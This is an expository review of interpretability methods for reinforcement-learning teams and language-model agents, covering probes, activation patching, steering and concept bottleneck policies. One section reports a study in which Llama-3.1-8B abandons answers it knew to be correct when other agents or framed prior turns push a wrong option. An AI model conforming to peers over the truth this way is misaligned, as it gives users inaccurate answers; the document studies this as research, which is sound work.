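*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) used a gridworld to look for a teammate's goal, which changes every episode, in an agent's hidden state. It builds on *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied a single agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. That agent's hidden state was laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. A linear probe on one square's numbers predicted whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which direction. It did this far better than a probe on the raw observation.

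The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would often be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1. For each possible answer, this metric combines the share of true cases that the probe finds with the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct. It then averages the scores, giving each answer equal weight. Always answering "never" for agent 3 would be 99% accurate but have a macro F1 of only about 0.33.

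In the gridworld test, two agents on a 9 × 7 grid had to reach goals at the ends of three corridors without colliding. Neither was told the other's goal. A probe on agent A's hidden state predicted B's corridor with a macro F1 of 0.344 at the start, which is chance, and 0.903 by step five.

This shows that the hidden state contained B's corridor, but perhaps only because it contained B's position. On such a small grid, an agent may well be in its corridor or just below it after five steps, so a linear probe on the raw observation might do equally well. The write-up reports no such probe. It does raise the possibility that the decoded intent is an artefact of the agents sharing network weights. This seems unlikely to explain the rise in probe accuracy, because the goals changed from episode to episode, so fixed weights could not contain them, and the probe was at chance before anyone had moved.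 Sharing weights may still have made B's movements easier for A's network to interpret, because the same network produced them.

The experimenter then tried the method on *Overcooked*, with agents that other researchers had trained. These agents' networks compressed a 5 × 5 kitchen into a single list of 64 numbers, so no part of the hidden state corresponded to a particular square. A probe could find a direction for "dish", but not where the dish was or who was holding it. The method failed only at locating information on the board. Mon-Williams and colleagues successfully probed flat hidden states in the same kitchen for a partner's speed, because speed isn't tied to a particular square.

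### Averages and failures

A probe's good average score can hide failures in the situations that matter most. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probes driving policies for where nearby vehicles will be one to four seconds later. It divides the area around the car into 64 cells and scores each probe by its gain over a probe on the raw input. For policies that imitate human drivers, the gain grew with the amount of training data up to about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off. The gain was larger for vehicles driving straight than for those turning or reversing. In near-collisions, the hidden states often encoded the dangerous vehicle's path too late to help.

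When a probe fails, it is hard to know why. In *SkyNet* (2026), a linear probe on a card-playing agent explained only 17% of the variation in the total of an opponent's hidden cards, even with the best of three representations. The network may have discarded the information or stored it in a non-linear form, or the opponent's play may have revealed little about the cards.

Allchin narrows down the possibilities by training the same type of network directly on the correct answers. In one task, the agent had to track whether it had seen an odd or even number of 1s. A recurrent network trained on the answers learned this perfectly, but probes on agents trained with a weak reinforcement-learning method did no better than chance. The network could therefore represent whether the count was odd or even, but training for reward had not led it to do so.

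### Random labels

Even a linear probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much by giving every word in a vocabulary a random part of speech and training probes to predict these made-up labels. The labels follow no grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising individual words. They called the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity, a check that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes:

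| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real labels, but the one with a hidden layer could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

Random labels can test whether a probe is memorising only if each label belongs to something that recurs across training and test episodes. If every episode gets its own random label, any probe will be at chance on new episodes, however well it memorises. Mon-Williams and colleagues used the same 46 partners in training and test episodes, so they could have assigned each partner a random speed. If a probe recovered the random speeds as well as the real ones, that would show that the hidden states differ between partners, but not that they are arranged by speed.

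A probe can also predict a fact from elapsed time if that fact is more common late in an episode. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models by shuffling the real labels only among hidden states from the same position in the text. Matiisen and colleagues avoided the effect of time by fitting a separate probe at each time step.

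### Readable but perhaps unused

These controls test whether the hidden state contains the information and how easily a linear model can read it, but not whether the agent's policy uses it.

Probing an agent's output also doesn't show whether the agent uses a teammate's goal. Matiisen and colleagues found that an agent's actions contained almost no information about its teammates' destinations, but an agent could use a teammate's destination to choose its own landmark even if its next acceleration didn't reveal the teammate's destination. Their shuffled agents did respond to fixed-goal partners, though perhaps only to the partners' current positions. The gridworld experimenter tested directly whether A used the goal, by pushing A's hidden state in the direction that the probe associated with a corridor. A's next-step action probabilities shifted slightly, but its longer-run behaviour did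 not change.

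## Altering hidden states to test whether information is used

Activation patching replaces part of an agent's hidden state with its value from another run, to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. It can therefore test whether a policy uses what a probe can read. Suppose agent A stands at a fork and has learned to take whichever path its teammate leaves free. A researcher can look for the part of A's network that makes it respond to the teammate as follows:

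1. Run the network with the teammate on the left and save the hidden state. A goes right.
2. Run it with the teammate on the right and everything else unchanged. A goes left.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite some of the hidden values with the saved ones and let the later layers finish the calculation.
4. Check whether A now goes right.

Suppose the layer has three units and A goes right whenever the score $-2h_1 + h_2$ is positive:

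| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Score | A goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate on the left | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2.5 | right |
| Teammate on the right | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | left |
| Teammate on the right, $h_1$ patched | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | right |
| Teammate on the right, $h_3$ patched | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | left |

A probe could decode the teammate's side equally well from $h_1$ or $h_3$, but only $h_1$ affects the action. Copying all three units would be uninformative, because the later layers would receive the same input as in the first run. Patching a whole layer is informative only if the later layers also get information from elsewhere, as when a recurrent agent combines a patched memory with a new observation.

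The two runs differ only in where the teammate stands, so the difference in $h_1$ must come from the teammate and not from a common cause. However, $h_1$ may encode the teammate's side or merely which path is blocked, and repeating the test with a crate in the teammate's place would help distinguish these. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends controlled pairs of inputs for this reason, along with control patches from unrelated states.

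### Deleting and steering

Deletion removes a component of the hidden state instead of replacing it. If $d$ is a direction of length one, the edited state is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

Deleting the $h_1$ direction sets $h_1$ to zero, so the score is 0.5 wherever the teammate stands and A always goes right. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, $h' = h + \alpha d$. With the teammate on the right, $\alpha = -2$ has the same effect as the patch, and a more negative $\alpha$ gives $h_1$ a value that neither run produced.

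| Edit | What a change in behaviour suggests | Why there may be no change |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The difference between the two runs at this site is enough to change the action | Later layers get the information from elsewhere |
| Deleting | The policy needs this component, unless the edit did general damage | The network holds a second copy |
| Steering | The policy responds to this direction, if random pushes of equal length do less | The policy reads the fact from another part of the state |

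When agents interact repeatedly, one altered action changes what everyone sees next. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, therefore replayed whole games after each edit to the hidden states. Their language models played ten-round games in pairs, and a one-sentence message before each round cut the average rate of switching between actions from 63.8% to 18.9%. For two of the models, they averaged the hidden states after messages about mutual benefit, did the same for self-interested messages, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They balanced the two sets of messages by the partner's last move so that the direction would not just encode that move.

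Deleting this direction in late layers whenever a model chose an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma made the models switch actions more often. This is evidence that their steady play depended on the deleted component. Deleting a random direction is a weak control, because a hidden state with thousands of numbers usually has only a small component along that direction to remove.

### Wrong answers from other agents

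Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, patched a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find where other agents' answers take effect. They picked 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy for which the model, when asked alone, gave the correct answer a probability above 80%. They then showed it replies from three other models prompted to argue for the same wrong option. The average probability of the correct answer fell by 76.4 percentage points.

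A language model keeps a separate hidden state for each piece of text, and its attention layers copy information between these positions. The researchers replaced the state at the last position, where the model chooses its answer, with the state from a run without the peers:

| Layer patched (of 32) | Probability of the right answer restored | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | about 0 | about 0% |
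| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 and later | about 0.74 | 96.8% |

A patch at layer 12 fails because later layers can still read the peers' replies from earlier positions. By layer 18, the last position has absorbed nearly all of their influence. Some of this pattern is inevitable, since that position alone determines the answer at the final layer, but the influence already arrives between layers 14 and 18, little more than halfway through the network. Separate patches showed that attention carried it. At layer 17, patching the attention output restored 0.547, while patching the other main component had no measurable effect. In Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, the influence arrived between the same layers.

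However, the state from the run without peers also contains the right answer. In a version of the task with no peers, probes on the last position identified the answer with 41% accuracy at layer 14 and 80% at layer 19. Layers 14 to 18 may therefore be where the model forms any answer, whether or not it comes from peers. Patching in a state from an unrelated question would help test this. If patching at the same layers also transferred that question's answer letter, the window would not be specific to peer influence.

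Kumarappan and Mujoo next used four peers, of which zero to four argued for the wrong answer and the rest for the right one. They patched ten layers in each case and presented the replies in two ways, either inside the user's message or as the model's own earlier turns. They counted the model as yielding if its hidden state at layer 25 was closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to that for the right one:

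| Wrong peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replies in the user's message** | under 13% | under 13% | under 13% | 12.75% | 80.25% |
| **Replies as the model's own turns** | 0% | 0.25% | 6.5% | 60.25% | 97.5% |

One dissenting peer was usually enough to protect the model when the peers' replies appeared in the user's message, but a majority could sway it when the replies looked like its own earlier turns. Patching restored more probability where the peers had done more harm, and the rise always occurred between layers 14 and 18. The researchers conclude that a single mechanism has a different threshold for each framing. This is plausible, but the same rise would appear if the model settled every answer in those layers.

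They also patched in both directions on 50 questions. When all three peers were wrong, the right answer had a probability of 0.176. Patching in states from runs where one of the three dissented raised this to 0.599, averaged over layers 14 to 18. In the runs with a dissenter, the probability was 0.842, and patching in states from the unanimous runs lowered it to 0.595. A dissenter's influence therefore enters at the same middle layers as that of unanimous peers.

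The researchers wrote or commissioned every reply, so no common cause can explain the link between the replies and the model's answers. But the effect may have little to do with other agents. The model yielded on 64% of questions when told only "The correct answer is X", compared with 75.75% when the replies came from three named peers.

### Moving an opponent's piece

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) applies patching to test whether a model uses the position of an opponent's piece. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to play tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. They built 100 pairs of boards that were identical except for the position of one opponent piece. Each board had a single best move, which differed between the two boards in a pair. They ran the model on one board while overwriting the hidden state at the answer position with the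 corresponding state from the other board.

Without a patch, the model played the other board's best move in 10 of 100 cases. A patch at layer 25 of 28 raised this to 66. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, presumably because later layers could still read the original board from the prompt. Only the opponent's piece differed between the two boards, so its position must have caused the change. At layer 25, though, the patch may have copied a move that the model had already chosen, so the result does not show how the model got from the piece's position to the move.

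As a control, Nagar and Tan patched in states from unrelated boards, and the model chose the unrelated board's move in only 12 cases. They conclude that the effect depends on the content of the paired board. But if layer 25 holds a nearly finished choice of move, we would expect the model to choose the unrelated board's move more often, unless the last three layers still check it against the current board.

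Nagar and Tan also tested a direction that separates boards where X is to move from boards where O is. A linear probe identified whose turn it was with perfect accuracy. The model writes X's moves as the numbers 1 to 9 and O's as 10 to 18, so a change of turn would be easy to see in its output. They steered along the direction at six layers with pushes of various sizes, and the model never switched from one player's numbers to the other's. Large pushes of the same length in random directions did disrupt its output, so the edits were reaching the calculation.

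The model may still use information about whose turn it is. It played 154 complete games without an illegal or unreadable move, which would be hard to do without knowing which player it was. The steering result shows only that this direction at these layers doesn't control the choice. *STAGE* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot policy. Probes could read the target object from the policy's hidden state, but patching in a different target at layer 16 barely changed how the robot moved. *STAGE* cautions that this does not prove the policy ignores the information.

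### Values the network never produces

Editing a hidden state may produce one that the network never computes. If one unit encodes the teammate's side and another encodes the teammate's distance from the left wall, patching only the first makes the two units encode contradictory positions. Such a state never occurred in training, so the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

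Patching along a direction can even create an effect that no real input has. Suppose unit $u$ is −1 when the teammate is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, but nothing later in the network reads $u$. Another unit, $v$, strongly affects the action but is always zero. Take the direction halfway between them, $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. It separates left from right perfectly, because $u$ does. Now patch only the component along $d$ from a "left" run, where $(u,v) = (-1,0)$, into a "right" run, where $(u,v) = (1,0)$. The component changes by $-\sqrt{2}$, so the edited state is

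$$(1,0) - \sqrt{2}\,d = (0,-1).$$

The patch has switched on $v$, so the action may change even though the teammate's side never affects it in real play. Researchers call this acting through a dormant pathway. Patching $u$ and $v$ together avoids this problem here because both values then come from the same real run.

The tool used to edit a hidden state can itself change behaviour. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features and then converts it back. This conversion alone lowered the probability of the peers' wrong answer by 9.4 percentage points, so the researchers measured their edits against the converted state. Restoring the features that the peers' replies had weakened lowered the probability by another 15.6 points, while resetting those the replies had strengthened lowered it by only 2.3.

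The researchers infer that peer pressure mostly suppresses the model's own reasoning rather than switching on a tendency to agree. But restoring both sets of features raised the probability of the right answer by only 3.5 points, and most of the rest of the probability lost by the peers' answer went to the other two wrong options. Steering against the average effect of peer pressure gave a similar result. The peers' answer fell by 32.5 points, and the right answer gained 10.5. Edits that merely made the model less certain could produce the same pattern.

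### Changing one site at a time

Suppose two units both turn on when a teammate is close, and agent A gives way if either is on. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change A's behavior, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that A uses neither. But A stops giving way when both are off.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a joint test for such interactions. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the network's output when one site has the value $u$ and the other $v$, and let 0 stand for a site's original value. The test computes

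$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

$T$ is zero if the two effects are additive. In the example, let $Y$ be 1 if A gives way and 0 otherwise. With both units switched off, $T = 0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$, so the test detects the interaction.

The problem is worse when one site feeds the other. Let $a$ be the output of the earlier site, with original value $a_0$, and suppose the later site normally computes $b = ma + c$. Patching the earlier site lets the later one recompute, so $b$ stays equal to $ma + c$. Patching the later site leaves $a$ at $a_0$. Either way, the product

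$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero. Two explanations of the network that differ by any multiple of this product will therefore fit every single-site result equally well, but can disagree about what happens when both sites change.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single-site patching misses if the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the sites' values. With two sites, such a polynomial has ten coefficients, and single-site patches can determine at most seven independent combinations of them, which leaves 30.0% undetermined. With five sites, they determine 16 of 56 and leave 71.4% undetermined.

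These percentages apply to idealised networks whose sites are linked by straight lines. In 185 runs with GPT-2 small and two newer Qwen models, every interaction of this kind was at least slightly visible under single-site patching. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted by the link between the sites was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) under joint patching as under single-site patching.

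They then ran the joint test on a well-studied part of GPT-2 small that helps complete sentences about, for example, John giving a drink to Mary. The later site copies the right name to the output. In the median run, changing the earlier site altered the later site's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest single deviation in a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions. A comparison with unrelated parts of the network was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to numerical noise, so Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

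Single-site results were therefore nearly right in this case, but the researchers could not have known that from single-site data. A cubic polynomial fitted to those data predicted $T$ with a typical error of 7.45 on the model's output scale, while predicting zero gave an error of 0.010. The joint test needs two extra runs for each pair of values. It also holds the later site's output fixed, so it does not test whether the earlier site changes what the later one computes.

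### Teams trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers have developed these tools mostly on single language models and have rarely applied them to reinforcement-learning teams. Poupart and colleagues made the case for using them in a 2025 position paper, which advocates what they call direct interpretability: examining policies after training without changing their design. They argue mainly that policies built to be understandable often perform worse, are hard to scale to several agents, and can fail to capture emergent behaviour. Methods applied after training also work on agents that already exist.

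Poupart and colleagues propose uses for patching and related tools but report no experiments. They suggest that intervening on hidden states might reveal what a learned message means to its receiver, and that steering might make a swarm more cooperative or spread its members among different goals. They also warn that such methods can create illusions of understanding, and that researchers lack agreed ways to check an explanation when nobody knows the true one. Others still prefer to build explanations into the agents. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) have each agent extract a few concepts from what it has observed and base its decisions on them.

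The closest later application is Jeon and colleagues' study of driving policies, one of which was trained by reinforcement learning. They found wrong predictions of other vehicles' movements in the hidden states and overwrote them with correct ones. In one case, the policy's car was driving straight with another vehicle alongside, but a probe showed that the planned path curved away. Correcting the prediction about the other vehicle straightened the plan. This is evidence that one part of the network uses what another part encodes about a nearby driver. But the researchers measured the improvement with a second probe, so the result shows safer plans in the hidden state, not necessarily safer driving.

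*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) applies deletion to a trained team in which one network sends a list of numbers, a kind of plan, to the networks that drive the individual cars. The researchers replaced the plan with zeros or random numbers, left the driving networks unchanged, and concluded from the rewards that the cars depend on the plan's content. However, zeros and random numbers may be unlike any plan the cars received in training, so substituting a real plan from another moment would better test whether the content matters.

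*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes existing work of this kind on language-model agents as limited to toy environments or static settings. Even simple experiments remain to be done on trained teams. One such experiment could use the cooks from Mon-Williams and colleagues, which assign their partner to preparing ingredients or serving soup. A researcher could find two episodes in which the kitchen looks the same but the partner is faster at a different job in each, then copy the cook's memory from one episode into the other. If the cook then gave its partner the other job, its memory must have influenced the choice.

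That memory also holds other information about the episode, so the next step would be to patch only the direction that a probe uses to read the partner's speed, then let the episode continue. These cooks adjusted when their partner changed halfway through, so a cook with a patched memory would probably correct the error after watching its partner work for a while.

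## Policies forced to decide through named concepts

A researcher who wants to patch only a cook's estimate of its partner's speed must first find that estimate in the hidden state. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues avoided this search in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2022) by building networks in which such estimates have fixed places. Their concept bottleneck policy turns an observation into estimates of named quantities, such as the direction a teammate is facing, and chooses an action from those estimates alone. Grupen's 2023 thesis describes the experiments in full.

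The design comes from concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for ordinary prediction tasks. One such model predicts the severity of arthritis from a knee scan. It first estimates features a doctor might look for, such as bone spurs and joint spacing, and then calculates the severity from these features alone.

The policy likewise has two parts, trained together:

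$$o \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; \hat c \;\xrightarrow{\;\pi^{\text{act}}\;}\; a.$$

The first part of the policy, $f$, maps the observation $o$ to a list of concept estimates $\hat c$, and the second part maps this list to an action $a$. Each agent observed its own position and orientation and an image of the 5 × 5 grid of squares around it. In the kitchen tasks, the concepts included the cooks' positions and orientations, whether a cook was holding a tomato, a dish or soup, and how many tomatoes were in the pot.

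If the network trained for reward alone, its "estimates" could be any numbers that happened to help. The researchers therefore added a penalty for wrong estimates:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_j L_j(c_j, \hat c_j).$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $c_j$ is the true value of concept $j$, taken from the simulator, and $L_j$ is the error in the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accurate estimates matter relative to reward. Accuracy is not part of the reward, so agents gain nothing by staying where the concepts are easy to estimate.

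### Overwriting a concept

A concept intervention replaces one estimate $\hat c_j$ with a chosen value $\bar c_j$, in the simplest case zero, at every step. Its effect is the reward that the team loses:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r\big(s_t, \pi^{\text{act}}(\hat c)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r\big(s_t, \pi^{\text{act}}(\hat c_{\,j \to \bar c_j})\big)\Big].$$

Grupen derives two tests from this. To detect coordination, a researcher overwrites everything an agent estimates about its teammate. A fall in reward indicates that the agent was using this information. To detect a "lazy" agent, which contributes nothing to the team, the researcher overwrites what the agent estimates about itself. An agent without usable estimates of its own position and orientation can hardly do useful work, so the team's reward should fall unless the agent was already contributing nothing.

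If overwriting the teammate concepts has no effect, Grupen concludes that the agents are not using signals from each other. This conclusion is too strong, because an agent can also respond to changes its teammate makes to the environment. A cook that fetches a dish when the pot is full depends on whoever filled it, but the number of tomatoes in the pot is not a teammate concept, so the test misses this dependence. The test also misses conventions, which is appropriate if the aim is to find information passed at run time.

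### Two ways to run the same kitchen

The researchers trained ten policies with $\lambda = 0.1$ in a kitchen with tomatoes, dishes and pots on both sides, so that cooks could share the work or each make soup alone. They tested each policy with and without the teammate concepts, on 100 episodes for each of five random seeds.

In one pair, one cook stayed at the bottom of the kitchen and carried tomatoes to the pot, while the other stayed at the top, fetched dishes and delivered the soup. Overwriting the teammate concepts made this pair's reward collapse. In another pair, the cooks worked separately on opposite sides, and the same intervention did not lower their reward. Recordings of both pairs matched the results of the test.

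The test can also compare kitchens by averaging the drop in reward over all the policies trained in each one. In a layout with an impassable divider, where the cooks had to pass items across it, reward fell almost to zero for every policy. In two layouts where passing items was efficient but optional, reward fell substantially but not to zero. The average drop was smaller in the kitchen with everything on both sides, because some pairs there worked independently. These averages depend on which policies training found as well as on the layout, and a different training method might produce more independent pairs in the same kitchen.

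For the laziness test, Grupen compared three teams. Reward fell sharply when both cooks were productive, slightly when only one was productive but the two shared a workspace, and not at all when one cook stood still throughout. Grupen interprets a smaller loss as a sign of a lazier cook. However, an unproductive cook that loses track of its own position may get in its partner's way, which would lower the reward even if the cook had contributed nothing before. Removing the cook from the kitchen would measure its contribution more directly.

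### The direction a teammate is facing

To find out which teammate concepts the coordinating cooks used, the researchers overwrote each one in turn. For both cooks, reward fell only when the researchers overwrote the teammate's orientation, not its position or what it was carrying.

Orientation may be so useful because a cook has to face an object to use it. In one recorded pair, the cook that collected tomatoes mostly faced south, towards the tomatoes, or east, towards the pot. Its partner could therefore tell from its orientation roughly how far along the soup was.

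If the network had never received the replacement value before, the collapse would be weak evidence about normal play. To check this, the researchers recorded each cook's most common orientation and the average output its partner's network gave when estimating it. They then used this output as the replacement, moving its peak to each of the four directions in turn. Some directions were familiar to the partner and others were rare, but reward fell in every case. It fell even when the replacement was the teammate's most common direction, which must often have been correct, so the cooks probably needed to know when their teammate turned.

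This mostly answers the objection. But as with activation patching, individually familiar values can still form an unfamiliar combination, such as a teammate that faces south for a whole episode while moving between the tomatoes and the pot. Substituting an orientation from another moment when the teammate stood in the same place would avoid this.

*Prism* (2026) partly tests whether the moves of Go-playing agents depend on their concepts. In each of 500 board positions, it replaces the agent's current concept with five others and counts how often the chosen move changes. It also measures how much each concept matters for winning by playing random legal moves whenever that concept is active. One concept was active in 15.4% of positions, and randomising the moves there cut the win rate against a standard Go program from 100% to 51.8%. Only three others caused significant drops, of 7% to 9%.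 This second test shows which positions need good moves, but any policy might lose games if it played randomly there.

The kitchen researchers also trained new cooks with orientation removed from the list of concepts. To coordinate, these cooks relied mainly on whether their teammate was holding soup. Grupen takes this as evidence that trained teams rely on narrow, brittle conventions, which may be why they often fail with unfamiliar partners. Pairing the cooks with unfamiliar partners would test that explanation. The result also shows that a single-concept test can find only the most important signal among those the researcher included. Orientation and holding soup both reveal something about the state of the cooking, and the cooks could learn to use either.

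### Roles in Capture the Flag

The researchers also applied concept interventions during training, in a two-against-two game of Capture the Flag. The red team was losing at checkpoint 45 but winning by checkpoint 55. Its reward could not reveal what each red agent had learned, so they overwrote the agents' estimates of orientations and flag positions:

| Estimate overwritten | First red agent | Second red agent |
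|---|---|---|
| Its own orientation | Reward falls | Reward falls |
| Orientation of the blue attacker | Reward falls | Reward falls |
| Orientations of the other two agents | No loss | Reward falls |
| Position of the red flag | Reward falls | Reward falls |
| Position of the blue flag | No loss | Reward falls |

Grupen inferred that the first agent was defending the red base while the second went to capture the blue flag and bring it back. A recording from the same checkpoint confirmed this. The recording would have been enough to identify the roles, but the interventions also showed that the defender's play depended on one particular opponent and hardly at all on its teammate, which a reward curve and a recording of the winning team could not have shown.

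### Graphs of interventions

Overwriting one agent's concept can also change the rewards other agents receive. With many agents and concepts, there are too many effects to interpret by eye, so Grupen summarises them in a graph. An invented game with levers and doors illustrates the method.

Agent 1 chooses a red or a blue lever, and then Agent 2 does the same. The colour of the wall shows which lever is correct, and each agent earns 1 for choosing it. If both are right, Agent 1 moves to a second room and chooses between two doors. A gold star marks the correct door, which earns Agent 1 another point. Suppose overwriting a concept makes the corresponding choice random. Agent 1's expected payoffs are then:

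| Choice made random | From the lever | From the door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 1's lever | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Agent 2's lever | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent 1's door | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If Agent 2 picks a lever at random, Agent 1 reaches the second room only half the time. If Agent 1 picks a door at random, it always reaches the room but picks the correct door only half the time. Either intervention therefore cuts Agent 1's payoff from 2 to 1.5.

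To build the graph, let $x_i$ be a list of every agent's average reward under intervention $i$. The method, Lasso neighbourhood selection, approximates each list by a weighted sum of the others:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\Big\lVert x_i - \sum_{k \neq i} \beta_k x_k \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_{k \neq i} |\beta_k|.$$

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. An edge joins two interventions if either has a non-zero weight in the other's approximation. In the example, an edge joins Agent 2's lever concept to Agent 1's door concept, and Grupen concludes that Agent 1's door choice relies heavily on Agent 2's lever choice.

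Agent 2's lever affects Agent 1's payoff by determining whether Agent 1 gets to choose a door, but Agent 1 uses the gold star to decide which door to take. The edge marks similar outcomes, and here the outcomes are similar because there are two doors. With ten doors, a random choice of door would leave Agent 1 with 1.1 points, closer to the 1 point it gets when its own lever is random than to the 1.5 it gets when Agent 2's lever is random. The graph might well look different, even though the agents would depend on each other exactly as before.

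The researchers applied the method to Clean Up, a version of the river-cleaning game that Jaques and colleagues used. Interventions seemed to reveal a link between Agents 1 and 2. Their rewards were correlated, both were stationary more often, and they ended up closer together. One could easily conclude that the two were coordinating their positions.

The graph of rewards had no edges linking Agent 1's concepts about Agent 2, or Agent 2's about Agent 1. It did have a strong edge between Agent 1's estimates of the nearest pollution's position and Agent 4's orientation. The same edge appeared in graphs based on idle time and the distances between agents. According to Grupen, Agent 4 went to the river to clean it, apples grew in the area it had left, and Agent 1 used both estimates to decide when to go and eat them. Overwriting either estimate made Agent 1 collide with Agent 2.

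The recorded collision is good evidence that Agents 1 and 2 only seemed to coordinate. The missing edges are weaker evidence, because a concept without edges can still be essential. In the lever game, Agent 1's own lever has no edge to any other concept, yet randomising it harms Agent 1's performance more than randomising any other. Checking whether Agent 1 uses its estimates of Agent 2 would require overwriting those estimates and seeing whether Agent 1 acts differently. The graph also doesn't fully support the account of Agent 4, since two overwritten estimates could send Agent 1 the same wrong way for unrelated reasons.

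### Information hidden in the estimates

Estimates are decimal numbers, and small differences between them can carry information unrelated to the named concept. This problem, known as concept leakage, breaks an assumption behind all these tests, that an estimate contains only information about the concept it is named for. Suppose a cook's teammate is holding soup, so the correct estimate is 1. The network might output 0.97 when a certain pot is free and 0.90 when it is not. Both are good estimates, with losses of $-\ln 0.97 \approx 0.03$ and $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, using the lower value adds less than 0.01 to the total loss. If knowing about the pot improves the cook's choices by more than that, training will favour the hidden signal.

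Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, raise the general objection that training ensures each component of the network can predict its concept, but not that it encodes nothing else. They propose adding a penalty on any information beyond the concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, provide two scores for measuring this leakage, one for leakage related to the task and one for leakage between concepts.

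Leakage between concepts matters most for detecting coordination. If a cook's estimate of its own position also encodes its teammate's position, overwriting the teammate concepts won't remove that information, and the cook may wrongly appear independent. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) similarly argues that a model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less to both corrected and corrupted concepts. A fall in reward after such an overwrite is therefore more informative than no fall.

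Grupen tested for leakage in Clean Up by replacing every concept estimate with the true value, again over 100 episodes and five seeds. This removes any signals hidden in the estimates, so agents that depended on them should do much worse. Reward fell only slightly, and Grupen concluded that there was some leakage but the agents were mostly estimating the concepts faithfully.

The small drop may understate the loss from removing hidden signals, because true values also correct the agents' mistakes, and that gain could have offset much of the loss. An agent that sees only 5 × 5 squares might learn the exact position of pollution outside its view. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), correcting a team's concept estimates partly made up for the differences between its training simulation and the real world. Rounding each yes-or-no estimate to 0 or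 1 would be a cleaner test, because it removes the extra decimals without adding information the agent couldn't see.

In a second, more reassuring check, the researchers trained cooks without letting reward influence the concept estimates, so reward could not push those parts of the network to encode hidden signals. These cooks scored about as well as the others. Hidden signals were evidently not necessary for a high score in that kitchen, though the original cooks may still have used some.

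*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that it is unclear in what sense leakage makes a model less interpretable when its list of concepts is incomplete. A partial explanation in terms of familiar concepts is still useful. This is a reasonable defence of a model that explains its predictions to experts, but it helps less here, because a researcher who concludes that two agents act independently needs to know that no information about the teammate leaked.

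### Choosing and labelling concepts

Concept bottleneck policies need a person to list the concepts and a source of their true values for training. Grupen acknowledges that having to list the concepts is a limitation, but replies that suitable ones are often intuitive, such as positions and orientations, and that a simulator can supply their values automatically. These values are harder to get outside simulators. *LICORICE* (2024) trains concept-based agents with few of them, and in some environments gets them from a model that interprets images.

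Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, address the choice of concepts. They consider a concept relevant if an agent without it would confuse situations that call for different actions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference in the value of any action between two states that the chosen concepts cannot tell apart. The reward lost by relying on these concepts is then at most

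$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The guarantee is loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the limit is $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$. But it gives a criterion for selecting concepts, which is to make $\varepsilon$ as small as possible.

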